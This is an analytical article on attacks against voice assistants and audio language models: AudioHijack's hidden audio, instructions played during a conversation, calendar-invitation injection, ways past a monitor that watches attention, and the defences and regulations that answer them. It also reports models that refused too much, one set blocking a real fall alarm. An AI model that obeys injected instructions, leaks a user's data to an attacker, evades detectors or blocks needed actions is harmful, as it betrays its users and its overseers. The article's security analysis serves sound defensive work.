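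The second term keeps the clip close to how the original recording x would sound in an echoing room with impulse response h, so a listener should mistake the changes for ordinary reverberation. The third term concerns attention, the weights that set how much each part of a language model's input counts towards the next piece of output. It adds a penalty if W, the model's average attention to the clip, falls below κ. As the clip gains influence, the user's own request loses it. The constants α and β balance the three terms.

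Some of the models posed a further difficulty because they replace each short piece of sound with the closest match from a fixed list of codes. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the match unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to adjust the sound. Chen's group calculated the gradient using a blend of the codes, weighted by how close each one was, so that the optimiser had a direction to follow.

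### AudioHijack's results

The group tested 13 models with public weights, using 100 new requests for each of ten unwanted responses. These included refusing to help, inventing facts and giving out a malicious link. Average success ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of response. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%, probably because its list of only 1,000 sound codes gives an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

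Three of the models could also use tools, in this case simulated ones:

| Unwanted action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for something chosen by the attacker | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Download a file | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The headline result of 79% to 96% seems to come from these tests, because the averages across the three models are 96% for the web search and 79% for the two-step task. Both ends of the range are therefore based on three models rather than 13.

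Each clip was 15 seconds long and took about half an hour to prepare. The attack is weaker in longer recordings because the rest of the audio also affects the model's response. When the group altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, a small model wrongly responded 97% of the time that it could not process the audio. The rate fell to 58% for a ten-minute recording, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

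The evidence that people can't hear the changes is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The changes were about 29 to 30 decibels quieter than the recording, or 3% to 4% of its amplitude. But Chen's group compared the altered clip with an echoing version of the original, so these figures don't include the echo. They also calculated sound quality rather than testing it with listeners. Someone who knew the original song might notice the echo but would be unlikely to suspect an attack.

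The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. Chen and colleagues then tried clips that had worked on their own copies against three commercial voice agents, two from Mistral and one on Microsoft's Azure service. The agents took unauthorised actions with tools 41% to 65% of the time. Two of the three are hosted versions of models the group already had, so high rates are not very surprising. The third, Mistral's larger model, shares only its audio encoder with the copy the group attacked. The attack still succeeded on it 14% to 65% of the time, depending on the response wanted. A private assistant built around a public audio encoder may therefore inherit part of the weakness.

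AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum report, quotes Chen as saying that closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are much harder to attack. Microsoft replied that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that it offers developers tools to add further protection. Mistral did not reply. Microsoft's point about the experiment is fair, since the simulated email tool lacked the checks that a careful developer would add. But Microsoft's approach leaves the protection to each developer, and some won't add it.

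### Whether AudioHijack works on a smart speaker

Press reports went further than the experiments. Futurism asked readers to imagine a video in the background hijacking their smart speaker, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) also mentions smart speakers. In the experiments, Chen's group supplied the audio as files, either to models on their own computers or through the companies' online interfaces. They report no test with a loudspeaker and microphone in a room, and leave phones and smart speakers to future work.

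Adversarial audio that works as a file often fails after crossing a room. It is unclear whether the disguise as reverberation would help, since a real room would add its own echo. Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who was not involved in the work, told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could also weaken the signal. Chen said that in more recent, unpublished experiments the team got the sound into a live voice chat, but without details it is hard to tell how closely that resembled using a speaker in a kitchen.

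However, the attack can be dangerous even when the sound isn't played aloud in a room. When someone asks a phone assistant to summarise a voice note or an online video, the assistant receives the recording as data, with little or no distortion. Tampering with such recordings is a more plausible use of AudioHijack today than playing a hidden sound on television.

### Instructions played while the user is talking

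The best evidence so far on sound in a room comes from AudioAgentSecurity, a set of tests published in July 2026. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who plays an instruction while the user is already talking to an assistant. The attacker doesn't need a wake word, because the user has opened the conversation, or the model's weights, because the instruction is some form of speech.

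The group disguised instructions in ten ways. Some used ultrasound, some distorted the speech until it resembled noise, and others used a dialect or foreign language that people nearby might hear without understanding. Most began with a phrase that made the instruction sound like an update to the task. The group mixed the disguised instructions with ordinary requests in about 2,000 recordings and gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools.

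On average, the models followed the attacker 49% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27%. Flash-Lite's lower rate doesn't make it usefully safer, because it probably missed many of the attacker's instructions for the same reason it missed the user's. Without an attack, it completed only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that understands distorted or foreign speech better will also understand more of what an attacker says.

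The attack tends to be noticeable because it interferes with users' requests. Under attack, the models completed 25% of these requests, down from 76%. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may look at the screen, though perhaps too late to stop the attack.

The ultrasonic instructions did best in these tests, at 82%, but the recordings went straight to the models, bypassing the microphone needed to turn ultrasound into speech. The physical tests are more informative. At half a metre, the average success rate across the disguises was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when the loudspeaker was at a right angle to the device. Foreign-language instructions sometimes worked from 5 metres, but the paper lists only individual successes and failures at that range.

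Liu's group also attacked a phone built around Doubao, a Chinese assistant, while 20 volunteers used it. The phone carried out about 60% of the ultrasonic instructions, and few volunteers noticed anything. In one demonstration, it texted the attacker a link to the user's live location. The volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, and the ultrasound required a signal generator and an amplifier, so the conditions were far from those in ordinary homes. But unlike the AudioHijack experiments, the test showed an assistant on a commercial phone acting on a bystander's instruction.

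In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five leading models against four kinds of injected audio and found that none consistently resisted all four.

### Asking the user first

In the AudioHijack table, Voxtral-Mini completed the two-step theft of the calendar 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the other two models, because it often asked for confirmation before sending the email. Nobody had set this up as a defence. Whether to ask was left to the model, and in most cases it sent the calendar without asking. A rule in the surrounding software that requires confirmation before every outgoing email would be more reliable.

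Yair's attack shows that the wording of the question matters too, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any question it writes. Ordinary software can instead turn the pending action into a fixed question in the user's language, such as "Open the living-room window?", and accept only an answer to that question. For serious actions, a prompt on the owner's phone is even better.

If the assistant confirmed every request, a household that makes 20 a day would face about 7,300 extra questions a year, and people would soon say "yes" without listening. It makes more sense to confirm only actions that spend money, send something out or open the home. A confirmation prompt on the phone is also hardest to use when people most need a voice assistant. SafeBreach notes that people mainly have their notifications read aloud when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving.

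Nassi and colleagues suggest two milder measures: a short countdown with a cancel button, and a notice afterwards with a button to reverse the action. These suit lights and heating, where a mistake does little harm, but they don't help much if the user is out of the room or the assistant has already sent an email.

### PINs and barred actions

A PIN is stronger confirmation than a "yes" because sending a calendar invitation or cloning a voice does not give an attacker the number. Amazon already requires apps that unlock cars to ask for a PIN or a one-time password. But a spoken PIN is easy to overhear or record, especially in a shared living room. An attacker who controls what the assistant says might also get it to ask for the PIN. Yair did not try this, but the assistant spoke his invented messages in the same voice that users trust. Typing the PIN on a phone avoids most of these problems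 but loses most of the convenience of a voice interface.

The most dependable limit is to leave an action out of the assistant's tools. If no tool can unlock the front door, an attacker who misleads the model still can't unlock it through the assistant. The manufacturer can still let the assistant lock the door, since locking it wrongly usually does less harm than unlocking it wrongly. But the limit most affects people who can't easily reach the door or handle a key, and who may have bought the lock for that reason. They could have the action switched on with a PIN, while it stays off for everyone else.

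A list of barred actions also has to cover what the devices do. A ban on unlocking doors would not have stopped the demonstration in Tel Aviv, which involved shutters, lights and a boiler. Owners can reduce the risk by disconnecting services they don't use by voice. Nassi's group recommends this but doesn't rely on it, because most people don't know what permissions their assistant has.

### Tracking where an instruction came from

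The software can also track which text came from the user and which came from outside. Nassi's group proposes that once the assistant has read an email or a calendar entry, it should not start another agent or change its long-term memory without the user's approval. This would stop the invitation from reaching Google Home, however cleverly the attacker worded it. It would also interrupt the earlier request to heat the house on a day at home, because in that case the calendar is meant to affect the heating. The user could approve a standing rule for this once, during setup, but would have to confirm each spontaneous request.

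Another suggested defense is to run the request twice, with and without the outside material, and check with the user when the two runs lead to different actions. If "what's on this week?" opens a window only when the model sees the real calendar, something is wrong. The second run takes extra time and computing power, and the comparison would also flag legitimate requests that depend on the calendar.

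The group estimated how much these measures would help, together with stricter checks on input and output, but did not test them. They scored the likelihood of an attack as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, such as how much expertise and equipment the attacker needs. Without defences, the calendar attack scores

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as very likely. With all the measures in place, the scores drop to

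(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.2

which counts as unlikely. The second line assumes that an attacker would need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and months of work. Yair got past Google's defences with ordinary sentences and some trial and error. Google had not installed exactly the measures in the estimate, so his success doesn't refute it, but it does suggest caution about guesses of how hard an attack will be.

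### Separating voices and watching the model

Keeping track of sources is harder with sound, because a microphone combines the sounds in a room into one stream. CADV, a defence by Liu and colleagues, separates the recording into two tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the quieter track. It blocks the request if that track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words. Users don't have to enrol their voices first, so CADV also works for guests.

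| Disguise | Attacks that worked without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 82% | 34% |
| Short pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| High-frequency sound | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Sped-up speech | 42% | 20% |

Over all ten disguises, the average fell from 49% to about 14%. The defence also blocked some genuine requests: at most 1.5% of them against background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. A family kitchen with the television on is probably more like the cafeteria than the park. At 20 requests a day, a 14% rate would block almost three genuine ones. The assistant could ask for confirmation instead, which is less annoying but still an interruption. CADV would also struggle with an attacker who used a clone of the user's voice, because the two tracks it compares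 would sound like the same person.

Separating voices doesn't protect against AudioHijack, in which the user supplies the recording. Chen and colleagues tried several other defences on one model. Warning the model about hidden instructions and giving it examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of response. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The check worked worst when the attack made the model refuse to help, because a refusal doesn't look malicious.

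A detector that examined the model's attention did much better. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct, because the altered clips drew an unusual amount of attention. When an attacker who knew about the detector made clips that drew less attention, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Only the party running the model can install such a detector, so an app developer who rents a model through an online interface would have to rely on the model's owner to install one.

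### An assistant that refuses too much

All these defences would be easier to build if the model alone could detect whether a person meant to give it a command. PromptShield Home tested this with acted scenes. The models avoided most wrong actions but, when working alone, took none of the three actions they should have taken. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an assistant that never did anything would have made the right decision in 82% of the scenes, so high accuracy is weak evidence that an assistant works well.

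Extra information didn't solve the problem. A model that received transcripts of the speech as well as the video acted in four of the 14 scenes that called for no action, compared with none or one without transcripts, apparently because the transcripts contained errors. A model that processed the sound directly asked the user what to do in most scenes, but its apparent caution was inconsistent. It changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated the test.

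When three models discussed a scene in different roles, they blocked every action, including the alarm for a real fall. When one model instead judged between the decisions of two others, the system completed one of the three necessary actions but also took one wrong action.

Zhang's group suggests combining the models with simpler detectors, which had reacted to every scene. For example, a motion sensor could detect a possible fall, and a language model could then rule out someone doing yoga. If the system always chose correctly between the two, it would have been right in 16 of the 17 scenes. This is a best case calculated in hindsight, because nobody has built the part that chooses, and the detectors' reactions were only estimates. The larger model needed about 60 gigabytes of memory on a specialised processor, which no home speaker has, so a household that wanted this protection would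 have to send video of its rooms to a data centre.

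## Choosing a threat model for a voice-controlled device

A manufacturer has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it can sensibly choose defences. Tracking where an instruction came from could stop a malicious calendar invitation, but it would not stop a child from ordering toys on a parent's account. The attackers worth worrying about also differ between a speaker that only switches lamps and one that can open a door.

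### How researchers classify attacks

*The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, the number of queries required, the medium that carries the sound and the distance it travels. The attacker may aim for a chosen command or for any error. The medium may be an uncompressed or compressed file, a telephone line or the air.

One way to describe an attacker's knowledge is to divide the recogniser into five parts: the task (such as transcribing English), the audio clean-up, the feature calculation, the neural network and the decoder. A white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker knows some and a black-box attacker knows only the task. A "no-box" attacker knows none of them. An example is someone whose phone calls pass through a surveillance system they can't access.

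Researchers don't always agree on these labels. Abdullah's group class DolphinAttack, the ultrasonic attack, as black-box, presumably because its inventors couldn't see inside the recognisers. Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, class it as white-box because anyone can take a device apart and test its microphone. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a threat model for a smart speaker should describe the attacker's knowledge of the hardware and of the recogniser separately.

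To judge an attack's range, Abdullah and colleagues use the average American room, which they put at 11 by 16 feet. Its diagonal is √(11² + 16²) ≈ 19 feet, or 5.9 metres, so an attack with that range works from anywhere in the room. DolphinAttack's range is much shorter than this, and the laser attack's is much longer.

Chen and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the system they exploit, from the air in the room to the software that interprets the words. They also distinguish disturbances that work on any recording from those made for a single one. For voice authentication, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* similarly examines how well an attack works across different speakers.

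Surveys of whole assistants cover more than the recogniser. Li, Kim and Sy (2021), in *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces*, list six places to attack Alexa, covering the collection, transmission, processing and storage of recordings. Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2020), in *Smart Home Personal Assistants*, follow a request through eight points, from the speaker to the lamp or lock. They found no published attacks on assistants at three of these points: the assistant's built-in apps, the online services of other device makers, and the connected devices. That may only mean few people had looked, since most of the research concerned the exchange between the user and the speaker.

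An attacker may also want to stop the assistant from working. *Personal Voice Assistant Security and Privacy* (2022) names denial of service by sound as a threat that deserves more attention, and *Voice Agents* (2026) describes attacks that keep an assistant talking so that it never acts. This would only annoy most people, but it could be dangerous for someone who relies on their voice to call for help.

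Abdullah's and Chen's classifications both include how an attack sounds to a listener, which matters only if someone is in the room. Neither includes whether anyone is present.

### When a plain command is enough

The usual limit on changes to an image, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, assumes an attacker who must start from a given photograph and alter it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to use an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing example. Researchers often justify the limit with altered stop signs that might fool a self-driving car, though someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

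Gilmer and colleagues suggest starting from what the attacker is free to do. An attacker who plays a command while people are listening has to avoid suspicion. If the house is empty, they can simply play a recording of a person saying "Alexa, turn off the lights".

That recording isn't an adversarial example, because the recogniser transcribes it correctly. In the notation above, δ is zero. Training the recogniser to resist small changes won't stop the attack and may help it, since a more robust recogniser should understand the command better through echoes and noise. A manufacturer that measured security only by accuracy on slightly altered audio would miss this attack.

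Hiding the command may achieve little even when someone is at home. Gilmer's group note that their example of a hidden command works only if the assistant doesn't confirm the request aloud. An owner who missed the command in a song might still hear the speaker announce the order.

An attacker can also play a command when nobody is there to hear it, instead of disguising the sound. Gong and Poellabauer describe experimental Android malware that needed no permissions from the owner. It monitored its surroundings, waited until nobody was near and then played a command through the phone's own loudspeaker. Gong and Poellabauer consider ordinary replay a limited threat because users notice it easily, but nobody would notice it in a house where everyone is at work. Edu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers worked out when people were using an Echo from the amount of encrypted data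 it sent. An internet provider, for example, could use this method to tell when a home was likely to be empty.

Keeping changes small does matter when commands are hidden in popular media. Many people would hear a plain command in a video, and some would complain. A hidden command might work for longer before anybody noticed, and Gilmer's group acknowledge this advantage. A limit on audible changes therefore suits a threat model about broadcasts much better than one about burglars.

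### Six kinds of attacker

The cheapest method for each attacker is usually something other than adversarial audio.

| Attacker | Access | Likely goal | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household member or abusive partner | Uses the device daily; may know the PIN or control the account | Purchases, monitoring or intimidation | Ordinary commands, or the device's app |
| Visitor, or someone outside a window | A few minutes in the room, or a spot within earshot | Entry, private information or a prank | Speaking, or playing a recording |
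| Maker of media | Loudspeakers in many homes | Publicity, mischief or fraud | A plain command in the soundtrack |
| Sender of messages | An email address or phone number | Private data or control of devices | Written instructions in a message |
| Voice-app developer | Anyone who opens the app | Passwords or personal data | A misleading name, or a change after review |
| Supplier of models | The model before it reaches a product | Hidden control over many products | Tampered training data |

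The strongest evidence of real misuse involves people inside the home. Edu and colleagues cite a child who ordered about $300 worth of goods on her mother's Amazon account. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), a paper on violence between partners, cites news reports of abusers using smart-home devices and observes that manufacturers design these products for homes where people trust each other. The reports concern smart homes in general, so they don't show how often abusers use the voice interface. An abuser who set up the devices and still controls the account may not need it.

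Some published threat models largely exclude attackers such as an abusive partner, who may have both a user profile and a voice that the device recognises. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, lists malicious insiders but assumes that authenticated user profiles are trustworthy. Liu and colleagues, in their work on instructions played during a conversation, trust nothing in the room except the user's voice. Edu and colleagues note that anyone in an Amazon household group could change settings such as the network connection without the main user's consent.

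The evidence for attacks by visitors and people outside comes from demonstrations. Edu and colleagues describe one in which researchers used an Echo to operate a connected door lock, as a burglar might, and to make a purchase. Liu and colleagues, who developed SUAD, an ultrasonic attack through a table, assume a cautious owner who would notice a strange object, so their attacker hides the equipment. None of these studies documents a real burglary, and most burglars would probably find it easier to break a window than to get past a voice check. Outsiders also gain less than relatives from ordering goods if they can't change the delivery address, a restriction some companies have introduced, because a relative can take the parcel when it arrives.

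The Burger King advertisement is the clearest case of someone deliberately triggering smart speakers in many homes, and it used an actor speaking plainly. Gong and Poellabauer warn that a single online video with a hidden command could reach millions of devices. Their warning follows from how people watch videos, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

Google said that nobody had maliciously exploited Gemini's calendar flaws. This is less reassuring than the lack of known laser attacks, because an attacker needs no special equipment to send a calendar invitation.

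*Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) includes malicious voice apps among the main technical threats. Edu and colleagues explain that an attacker could give an app a misleading name because Alexa seemed to pick the longest app name that matched a request. For example, "talk to Tutor Head for me please" would open an app called "Tutor Head For Me" instead of "Tutor Head". However, Lentzsch and colleagues found no substantial abuse of names that merely sound alike.

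Tampering by a supplier has so far been shown only in the laboratory. In 2020, Abdullah's group knew of no published attack that poisoned the training data of a speech model. Researchers have since built backdoors into several such models. *Aegis* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents in settings such as bank call centres, includes data poisoning among its five attack scenarios. A good backdoor would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases outside the laboratory is weak evidence that they are rare.

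Researchers in other areas of security have also noticed that real attackers prefer simple methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for network intrusion detection software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and notes that some were academic demonstrations without malice.

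None of this work is specifically about voice assistants, and a hidden command might leave no trace that its victim would recognise. The pattern could also change if somebody packaged gradient attacks in easy-to-use software. For now, the evidence gives a manufacturer with a limited budget more reason to worry about children, partners and advertisements than about songs altered to carry hidden commands.

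### A worked example for three devices

An attack has to get through every stage between the sound and the action. Its chance of success is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(arrives) · P(wakes | arrives) · P(understood | wakes) · P(voice accepted | understood) · P(action allowed | accepted)

Suppose an online video contains a plainly spoken command. One household that plays it has a kitchen speaker that controls lights. Another has a speaker that can buy things or unlock a door, with a voice check and a spoken confirmation. In a third case, an attacker hides instructions in a message to someone whose phone assistant reads messages aloud. This attack "arrives" when the owner asks to hear the message, and it is "understood" if the assistant follows the instructions.

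All the figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Stage | Speaker with lights | Speaker that buys or unlocks | Phone that reads messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Wakes | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Understood | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Voice accepted | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Action allowed | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 36% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The phone wakes and accepts the voice every time because its real owner is speaking. The attacker's instructions come in with the message, after the wake-word and voice checks.

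Doubling any one figure doubles the total, so the figures that might be badly wrong deserve checking. The 50% for a spoken confirmation could easily be too low, since a recording can include the "yes", as it did when researchers made an Echo command itself. Raising it to 100% would bring the total for the second speaker to 10.8%.

The next table adds one defence at a time. A stricter wake-word detector responds to half as many recordings, and liveness detection lets through one loudspeaker in ten. A prompt on the owner's phone replaces any spoken confirmation, and the owner approves one false request in 50. Source tracking stops 99% of instructions in outside text from causing an action. These figures are also illustrative.

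| Defence | Speaker with lights | Speaker that buys or unlocks | Phone that reads messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Stricter wake-word detector | 18% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Liveness detection | 3.6% | 0.54% | 1.5% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Source tracking | 36% | 5.4% | 0.015% |

For purchases and locks, the phone prompt reduces the total the most, by a factor of 25. It also has the largest effect for lights, but few people would want to take out a phone to switch on a lamp. Liveness detection is the next best defense for lights, if it doesn't reject too many real people. A manufacturer could also reasonably decide that a lamp isn't worth protecting.

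For messages, source tracking does best, but only because it is assumed to stop 99%. If it stopped 95%, the total would be 0.075% and the prompt would be slightly better. The unchanged entries are more reliable than the ranking because they don't depend on the figures chosen. A better wake-word detector or liveness test can't stop instructions in a message that the owner has asked to hear.

The right defense changes again with a different attacker. Liveness detection doesn't stop a child who speaks to the device in person, and a phone prompt helps only if the child can't get hold of the phone. Gong and Poellabauer describe VSButton, which accepts commands only when Wi-Fi signals show that somebody indoors is moving. That works well for an empty house, but it would rarely stop the command in the video, because someone is probably at home watching it. It would also ignore an owner who was sitting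 still.

### Repeated tries and large audiences

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Tries | Speaker with lights | Speaker that buys or unlocks | Phone that reads messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 74% | 15% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 99% | 43% | 14% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 94% | 53% |

An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 can be a serious threat if nothing limits the number of tries. But real tries are rarely independent. If half of the homes always play videos out of the speaker's earshot, repeating the clip never helps there, so ten tries turn on the lights in 50% of homes instead of the 99% expected if tries were independent.

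How well a PIN protects a voice assistant depends on how many guesses an attacker gets. Edu and colleagues reported in 2020 that Alexa cancelled an order after two wrong PINs but let the person start another order immediately, as often as they liked. Amazon may have fixed this since. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. At 15 seconds a guess, someone alone with the speaker could try 240 PINs in an hour, a 2.4% chance of finding a random PIN, or 1,920 in eight hours, a 19% chance. Locking the feature after a few wrong guesses would reduce the chance to almost nothing, but a mischievous child could then lock the parents out.

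An attack that reaches many homes can succeed in a large number of them even if its chance in each is small. If a command plays in N homes and succeeds in each with probability p, the expected number of successes is N · p. A success rate of one in a thousand would therefore mean about a thousand successes across a million homes. Even with the phone prompt, the example's 0.22% would come to about 2,200 homes in a million. Such odds are useless to a burglar targeting one home, but they might be enough for a fraudster who doesn't care which homes respond.

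The expected number is right even if the homes aren't independent, but the attack may succeed in nearly all of them or almost none, because speakers that share a recogniser in the cloud tend to respond in the same way. Sharing a recogniser helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One change on the company's servers can protect every home within hours, as happened with the Burger King advertisement, whereas protecting a million microphones against ultrasound would take longer.

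### Laws and technical standards

ETSI, a European standards body, publishes EN 303 645, a security baseline for consumer devices that connect to the internet. IoT Global Network's *ETSI debuts security framework for IoT devices amid cybersecurity concerns* lists smart home assistants among the products the baseline covers. Its requirements deal with passwords, vulnerability reports, software updates, secure storage and communication, personal data and input validation. One could stretch the input validation rule to cover speech, but no requirement is aimed at hidden commands or loudspeakers.

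The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime, in force since April 2024, makes a small part of that baseline compulsory. Manufacturers may not use universal default or easily guessed passwords. They must tell people how to report security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. None of these duties concerns sound, so a speaker that acts on commands from television advertisements could still comply.

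The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much more of manufacturers, who must address security risks from the design stage and manage vulnerabilities and updates over a product's lifetime, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. It classes general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, whose manufacturers face stricter rules on proving compliance, according to JD Supra's *New EU Regulation Clarifies Cybersecurity Rules for IoT Devices*.

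The Act doesn't mention sound as an attack route, but manufacturers have to match a product's security to its risks, including those from its "reasonably foreseeable use", as a recital reproduced by Europalov puts it. A television in the same room as a smart speaker is clearly foreseeable, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving it out of its risk assessment. The Act doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

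ETSI's draft standard for the Act, *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), calls for authentication before functions that can cause harm, permissions that people can revoke, an indicator that shows when the device is capturing audio, and a way to switch capture off. It also calls for protection against replay in all but the weakest authentication methods. If assessors apply that to voices as well as to network messages, a recording of the owner should no longer be enough to open a door.

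None of the draft's requirement headings mentions ultrasound, hidden commands or loudspeakers. Its tests of input cleaning use common code-injection patterns, which threaten ordinary software more than speech recognition. The authentication rule is probably more useful against sound-based attacks, because it applies to the harmful action however the command arrived. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* reports that the standards were due for approval between September and November 2026.

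An earlier specification from ETSI (2024) says that a voice-controlled device "shall validate the voice input to filter out hidden voice commands" and respond only to human voices. It mentions commands outside the range of hearing, commands masked by noise and sounds made for adversarial machine learning. It also recommends optional voice recognition to keep out unwanted users, and a physical switch for the microphone. According to ETSI, the rule on hidden commands has no counterpart in its general baseline.

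The specification is voluntary and doesn't cover assistants built into cars. The rule sets no limit on how many hidden commands a device may miss or how many genuine ones it may reject. It is also unclear whether a plain recording counts as a human voice. A separate rule requires manufacturers to prevent repeated guessing of credentials over network interfaces, but it may not cover a PIN spoken aloud.
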